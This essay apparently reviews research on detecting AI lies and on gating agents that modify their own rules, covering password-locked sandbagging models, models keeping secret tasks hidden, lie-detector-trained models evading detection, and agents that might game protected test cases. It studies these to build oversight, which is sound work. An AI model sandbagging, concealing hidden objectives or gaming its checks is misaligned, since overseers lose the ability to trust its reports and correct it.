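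A model trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password may also have believed some of its wrong answers. But when shown those answers as quotations, it identified false ones with an AUROC of 0.87, so it could often recognise the errors.

Training improved lie detection only slightly. Untrained models already classified their own quoted statements with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best combination of training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Most of the detectors also flagged around 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary requests. Some of those flags were correct, but if 1% of the ordinary answers were lies, at least 80% of the flags would be false alarms. A person who had to read every flagged answer would soon be in the same position as Turan's tired reviewer.

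Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate honest persona that would share the assistant's knowledge but not its habits. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it changed how the ordinary assistant behaved. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents the second problem by keeping the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't alter the main model or reduce its performance, but the persona's reports may still be false.

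### Training models to admit mistakes

A much narrower kind of training had a surprisingly broad effect. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used 385 school-level questions to make 770 short conversations, two per question, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. These trained GPT-4.1 to give the supplied answer and then, when asked, to say truthfully whether it was correct.

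To test the result, Li and colleagues gave the model an open task and a secret one. In one case the open task was to book travel for visitors to a conference, and the secret one was to use only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. They told the model to keep this confidential. When asked directly afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in no more than 1% of runs with no secret task. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the secret task's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model a cover story did not change how much the questions recovered.

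However, the test put the secret task in the model's own prompt, so the model only had to repeat its instructions and didn't need to examine its motives. It also confessed whether or not it had carried out the task, which succeeded in 45 to 100% of runs. The confession therefore revealed what the model had been told to do but not what it had done, and a gate usually requires both pieces of information.

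Questions about harm worked least well, partly because an overpriced flight is undesirable but not obviously harmful. The trained model carried out secret tasks as successfully as before. It was also less obedient in general, following system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the order to keep the task secret was also a system instruction, some of the extra honesty may come from disobeying that order. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause.

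One of their experiments separates honesty from correctness particularly well. It used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training the model to call that answer false and the right one true removed most of the transfer to secret tasks. Training it instead to endorse the wrong answer it believed restored much of the transfer. The training seems to work by rewarding the model for saying what it believes. It would not correct sincere mistakes, since a model that believes a bad patch is good is already saying what it believes when it calls the patch good.

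### The cost of practising mistakes

The original method trains the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, transfer largely disappeared. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later measured how much accuracy the training loses on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. A model trained to give wrong answers supplied to it got 48% of these questions wrong, and the model from the original study got 43% wrong. Li and colleagues had found a much smaller effect on three harder tests, where the trained model did as well as GPT-4.1 once it reasoned step by step.

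Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 had actually made. The error rate fell to 11%, close to the original model's, which they give as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another. But honesty transferred less well. In one test, they prompted each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied errors admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones, a balanced accuracy of 74%. For the model trained on real mistakes, the gap was five points, or a balanced accuracy of about 53%.

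The reason is unclear. If the model believes its real mistakes, training it to reject them could teach it to contradict its beliefs, as in the earlier experiment with hard questions. But weakly held and strongly held mistakes led to almost the same result. Chaurasia and colleagues consider that small test exploratory, and they used only GPT-4.1, mostly with one training run per version.

A coding agent's ordinary errors are more like real mistakes than like secret tasks, and on real mistakes the ranking was reversed. The model trained on real mistakes rejected 47% of wrong answers of a kind that GPT-4.1 itself gives, while the other rejected 27%. This comparison covered only wrong answers, so the first model may just have been more inclined to reject any answer. Still, it could be the better one for reviewing everyday work, even though it looks worse at confessing hidden instructions.

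### Honest reports or approved answers

Training for honesty can reward a model for reports that match the trainer's expectations, whether or not they reflect the information the model has. For example, rewarding every admission of a mistake may produce more admissions without making them more accurate.

Something like this happened to Qwen3-32B in the study of censored models. When asked directly, it admitted fault in 27% of its truthful answers before honesty fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, while the share of false answers it admitted stayed at about 77 to 78%. Its admissions therefore became a weaker sign that an answer was false. This wasn't inevitable, since the smaller model improved on the same question, though only from worse than guessing to 63%.

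Hopkins and colleagues found a related problem when they trained Gemma 3 models to classify lies. They fine-tuned the models on half of their lie categories, with about 5,000 labelled examples per category, and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained categories but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting. A detector trained to spot false claims of being unable to draw pictures with text characters also spotted deliberately poor chess, but one trained on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay. The detectors had apparently learned features of particular kinds of lies rather than a general way to recognize lying.

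Errors in the labels could explain part of this, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more complete information. If some of the "lies" were sincere mistakes, or came from influences the model couldn't detect, the model was being trained to report something it had no way of knowing. A model can respond to that by inventing an answer, as Qwen3.5-9B did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study when it wasn't given the accuracy figure it had been trained to use.

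Using a lie detector in the training reward adds another risk, because a model can earn the reward by lying in ways the detector misses. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), such training led to honesty under some conditions and evasion under others. One condition for honesty was that the detector caught a high share of lies. Wang and colleagues built detectors that might not catch enough lies to meet this condition, and they didn't test whether the detectors would withstand such training.

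The results with secret tasks are the best evidence against the objection that GPT-4.1 learned only to confess on demand. If it had, it should also have confessed in the runs without a secret task, but it almost never did. It also named an airline that appeared nowhere in its training, which it could not have done by repeating a memorised confession. The model had learned to report something specific and true, at least when the truth was written in its prompt.

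The same is harder to show for facts about a model's own decision process, but Guo, Ruis and colleagues present some encouraging evidence in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than that of the models they were supposed to describe, which simple imitation wouldn't produce. This happened only while the explanations used for training stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour, which shifted during training. A developer who relies on such training would therefore have to keep checking the explanations against what the model does.

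## Testing a proposed change instead of asking its author

Developers can often check a model's account of a change by testing the change directly. The model proposes a change, software runs the task with the change in place, and the measured result determines whether the change is accepted, regardless of how confident the model is.

### A gate that replays failures

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built such a gate for agents that write their own operating rules. The language model stays the same because the rules are kept in a workspace outside it, where the agent looks them up as it works. The agent can propose any rule, but it can't edit the gate, the scores or the stored cases.

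Suppose an agent keeps deleting the wrong file. After each turn, the system scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if a score drops more than 0.15 below its earlier peak, or if ten scored steps bring no real gain while the peak is still under 0.5. A low score alone isn't enough, because a long job often looks bad halfway through. If a closer check also finds a specific error, such as a wrong tool call, the system stores the session for replay and leaves the agent a notice. The agent then inspects the record and writes a rule, such as "verify the path before deleting anything".

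The rule applies provisionally while the gate replays up to three stored failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions with some good scores that the rule mustn't lower. The gate rejects the rule if any score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more. Otherwise, the rule becomes permanent if it raises its target score by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failures.

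Tayebati and colleagues tried this with four models on app tasks, command-line work and customer-service dialogues. Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It decided 803 of the proposals by replay, keeping 420 and rejecting 383. Of those rejected, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only for that improvement would have kept all 211, a third of the 631 replayed rules that passed that check.

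Some of this damage may be chance, because the gate compares the replay with the scores it recorded when it stored the session, not with a new run without the rule. It stored the failure because a score was bad, and it protects other scores because they were good. Agents' results vary from run to run, so bad scores tend to rise on a second attempt and good ones tend to fall, whatever the rule does. A useless rule could therefore appear to fix one thing and break another. Other rules the gate accepted after storing the session could also have caused the difference. Replaying each case with and without the new rule would separate these explanations. Tayebati and colleagues say they didn't measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict.

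The count could also be too low. Each round checked at most two protected cases, and the system didn't pick them for their relevance to the rule, so the checks probably missed some damage. The 211 rules are good evidence that a fix for one failure often has side effects, but 55% isn't a reliable estimate of how often.

Most of the scores come from model judges, so the gate still depends on model judgment, though not on the author's opinion of its own rule. In early tests, the judges blamed the agent for harmlessly reading its own notices and rules in 14% of their sampled explanations. Clearer instructions cut this to 0.17%.

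### When the gate can't replay

Some tasks can't be replayed, and some replays are inconclusive. In either case, the harness monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This forward trial includes no protected cases. It is also easy to pass when there is no earlier record of the failure, because the harness then assumes that it happened in every session. Suppose such a failure actually occurs in 70% of sessions, with or without the rule. The rule passes unless the failure occurs in all three sessions, so it has a 66% chance of being kept.

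According to the paper, forward trials decided all the proposals that replay didn't. If so, about two-thirds of the rules the harness kept were accepted through the weaker test.

Agents with the harness scored higher than the same agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. The agents without the harness had no rules at all, so these results don't show that the gate helped. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, the gate couldn't replay anything and rejected no rules, but average scores still rose. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the same system with every proposed rule going straight into use.

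### Rules that pass one at a time

A set of rules can do harm even if each rule passed its own test. In the run with GPT-5.6 Luna on app tasks, the harness raised the average score by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks and lowered it by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have performed worse with so much extra text.

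The paper gives such figures for five configurations, and this decline is clear in only one of them. Among five configurations, a trend that strong would appear in at least one by chance about 10% of the time. Three of the other four showed no decline. The fourth did, but it had only ten tasks and its number of rules stayed at about seven.

The harness's second check for this problem replays all the stored cases under all the active rules. Tayebati and colleagues explain that it could not have caught the decline, because it covers only stored failures and reacts only when the score on one of them falls by at least 0.05. This loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. A developer could catch such a loss by regularly running a sample of ordinary tasks with and without the whole set of rules.

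### Whether a diagnosis leads to a repair

An agent's explanation of a failure might still be valuable if it led to better changes. Rong He tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), using public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit the code of coding agents, usually their own. In a typical round, a reasoning model reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement, a coding agent implements it, and a benchmark scores the new version. The system picks that task at random from all those the old version failed. If the diagnosis guides the edit, the new version should therefore solve that task more often than it solves the others.

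The logs show no sign that edits were more likely to repair the failures that prompted them than other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failures that prompted edits and 11.6% for the others, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight points or more, but could easily have missed a small one.

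The diagnoses may still have been useful. The reasoning model had instructions to propose general improvements, and the coding agent never saw the failed task. An edit that removed a cause shared by every failure would help equally on all the failed tasks, so the chosen task would show no advantage.

The best agent nevertheless reached 50% on SWE-bench Verified. A typical edit in that run repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated the process with edits that had no effect on average, and keeping the versions that scored well still produced a median best score of 51%. Testing and selection could therefore explain the progress even if the diagnoses contributed nothing, although the simulation can't establish that this is what happened.

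Feedback had a clearer effect in a controlled experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, revised the instructions it followed when answering 180 questions. For each revision, it saw a question it had failed and the right answer. Of 27 revisions, 14 corrected the answer to the question that had prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on average, because a typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 right ones wrong. Many of those 44 were marked wrong only because they were too long or in the wrong format, and more lenient scoring halved the loss.

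A follow-up kept the target question the same and varied which failure the editor saw. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often after seeing the failure on that question than after seeing one on a similar question. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. In a third setting, an agent that wrote small programs did equally well with either failure, probably because similar failures had the same cause.

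Rong He also tested the model's diagnoses against a known cause by planting bad rules in its instructions. One rule told the model to round results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the model recognised that it had applied this rule where it shouldn't, and all five revisions fixed the problem. Another rule told it to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In six of 12 cases, the model claimed it had failed to follow this rule when it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two of them stated the rule more firmly. The samples are small, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Rong He or Claude classified the diagnoses.

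So a correct diagnosis can lead to a good repair, but it doesn't show what else the repair will break. These models were small, and the Darwin Gödel Machine runs used models from 2024, so current editors may do better.

### Why some useless changes pass

A useless change can still pass a test by luck. Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes that do nothing, and the gate tests each at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 changes fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. With 100 useless changes, it is over 99%.

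A gate that compares many scores can reject good changes by chance. A full round in the Self-Healing Harness replays five sessions and compares at least four scores in each, for a total of at least 20 comparisons. If each score had a 2% chance of falling by 0.05 through bad luck, and the falls were independent, a gate making 20 comparisons would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time.

Checking the results too often causes a similar problem within a single test. An ordinary 5% test assumes that the number of comparisons is fixed in advance. If the gate checks after every comparison and accepts the change as soon as it looks better, each check is another chance for a useless change to pass by luck. With no limit on the number of comparisons, it will eventually pass.

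### A test that allows repeated looks

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this problem with a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gain at one planned sample size. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every comparison, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true gain. The gate can therefore check after each comparison and accept the change once the whole interval lies above zero. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted.

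The intervals have to be wider to allow for this. If each comparison gives a difference in score between −1 and 1, the interval after *n* comparisons extends on either side of the average by

(1/*n*) √[(*ρ* + *n*)(2 ln(2/*α*) + ln((*ρ* + *n*)/*ρ*))],

where *α* is the permitted error rate and *ρ* determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With *α* at 5% and *ρ* at 100, the interval extends by 0.40 after 100 comparisons and 0.035 after 10,000. A change that raised the success rate by 10 percentage points would typically need about 1,100 comparisons to pass. The formula allows for very variable scores, so a method that adapts to steadier ones could need fewer.

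A bet can show why the error stays bounded. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), on which Sengupta's gate builds, uses a version of this bet directly. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the new version in each comparison, so the stake grows by half if the new version does better, halves if it does worse, and stays the same after a tie. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which would take eight wins in a row from the start.

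If the change is useless, the bet is at best fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If 1,000 useless changes each start with a stake of 1 and stop betting at 20, their stakes can't total more than 1,000 on average, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach 20. A confidence sequence applies the same reasoning to every possible size of gain and excludes the sizes that the bets have made implausible.

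### One error budget for many changes

This limits the error for one change, but 20 useless changes would still have 20 chances to pass. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a single error budget among all the tests. In one of their schedules, test number *k* gets an error rate of

5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the agent proposes. The chance of ever accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent, provided that each one is valid on its own.

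Wu and colleagues compared several gates for accepting or rejecting changes to a numerical program's settings, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. In 76.5% of runs, a gate that made only eight comparisons per change accepted at least one change that didn't help. Requiring a stricter test to confirm each apparent gain prevented this in every run and raised the program's final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but took about nine times as many comparisons.

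The shared budget had no benefit in that experiment, since separate tests at the 5% level also made no errors and cost slightly less. In four artificial settings, it cut the share of runs that accepted a change that didn't help from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. But final performance was lower in all four, because the shared budget also rejected more real improvements. One modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the stricter level left for the tenth test.

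Nearly all the errors that the shared budget prevented were accepted changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. Whether preventing them justifies the lost improvements depends on the gate's purpose. A developer who only wants a better agent can tolerate some useless changes, but they matter if the gate is meant to block unnecessary changes.

Sengupta's results illustrate both why such a gate is needed and how slow it can be. On 52 software tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 29 in a control run and 36 in a run with only the confidence-sequence gate added, the best result of any configuration. But the gate had accepted no edits, so both runs used the same setup and the seven-task difference was luck. The paper's headline improvement for its full set of methods was only five tasks, from a single run. That set didn't include the gate, because one round of gating took about 90 minutes, while everything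 else combined took about seven.

Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent chooses the edits and each edit changes the conditions of later tests. Another weakness is that this gate can be set to tolerate a small loss. If every accepted change may lose up to one percentage point, ten changes may lose up to ten. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that calls this gradual decline "bio-creep".

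### What testing costs and misses

The Self-Healing Harness was cheaper to run, but it still raised the total bill by 72% and made tasks take 1.7 to 7 times as long. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude from a mathematical analysis that the resources needed for verification and evaluation set the limit on how far such a system can improve. A developer can use fewer resources by discarding obvious failures with a cheap test before running a stricter test on fresh cases.

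Replay also needs a way to restore the starting conditions. This is easy for a code repository, but the harness couldn't rebuild Terminal-Bench's environments for each rule. A shop can test a new email rule by replaying old threads with a simulated supplier, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Once a payment or message has gone out, a test can at most inform the next decision.

A gate that relies on weak tests can approve bad changes, however carefully it analyses the scores. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a system that selects changes by their measured scores can still accept ones that overfit, meaning that they suit the test cases and little else, or that lose earlier abilities. *Harness-R1* (2026) has this weakness. Its 9-billion-parameter editor, trained on the measured results of its edits, beat the much larger GLM-5.2 by 53.6% to 48.8%, but the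 training reward came from the same tasks that had supplied the failures. The paper leaves rewards based on unseen tasks to future work. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends regression tests on held-out tasks, a limited release before the full one, and a way to undo the change.

Some effects go unnoticed because nobody measures them. If a shop's assistant stopped asking customers to confirm a new address, it would finish more orders, and a gate that scored only completed orders would approve the change. Tayebati and colleagues measured whether their agents did tasks reliably, so their gate can't rule out a loss of safety. They also assumed that the agent wouldn't try to get around the gate. An agent that could read or edit the protected cases might learn to pass them without improving, so the developer has to keep them out of its reach.

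### What the author can still contribute

Testing everything is impractical, so someone has to choose what to test. The agent that wrote a change has useful information about what the change should fix. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent edited the software around a coding model. Before each round of 89 tasks, it predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break.

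| Prediction | Named tasks that changed as predicted | The same for random picks | Actual changes it had named | The same for random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Breakages | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted fixes about five times as well as random picks, so its list is a sensible place to start testing. But it missed eight of every nine breakages, so a gate that checked only the tasks it considered at risk would miss most of the damage. The developer should choose most of the protected cases another way, such as at random or by their similarity to the change.

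Other predictions of this kind are less accurate. *VERSE* (2026) gives its editing agent notes on earlier rounds. According to these notes, only 0 to 16% of predicted fixes worked when the agent hadn't tested them. About half of the results that changed in a single run also failed to repeat. The notes include an instruction to try each draft on two tasks the agent expects to fix and one that already works. *Harness-S* (2026) also has the editor submit a review of its own change, but uses measured runs on up to 30 tasks, including up to ten that already worked, to decide whether the change succeeded.

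Written predictions also let a developer check the agent's explanation, not just the score. In an example from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a score rose from 10.0 to 62.5 after an edit, but only one of the five fixes the agent had predicted occurred. The system still recorded the prediction as confirmed because the score had risen. The edit probably helped, but the agent was mostly wrong about which tasks it would help.

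The agent can also write tests. In Sengupta's system, a model writes a test from the bug report, and the system accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. This excludes tests that would pass regardless of the patch, although a test can fail on the old code for a reason unrelated to the bug. Sengupta therefore calls a patch that passes these tests "promising" and judges it with tests the model hasn't seen.

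In each of these roles, a poor self-assessment does less harm than it would if the gate acted on it directly. If the agent ranks a useless change first, the gate wastes a test on it. If it ranks a good change last, the gate may run out of tests before reaching it. A developer might therefore reserve some tests for changes picked at random.
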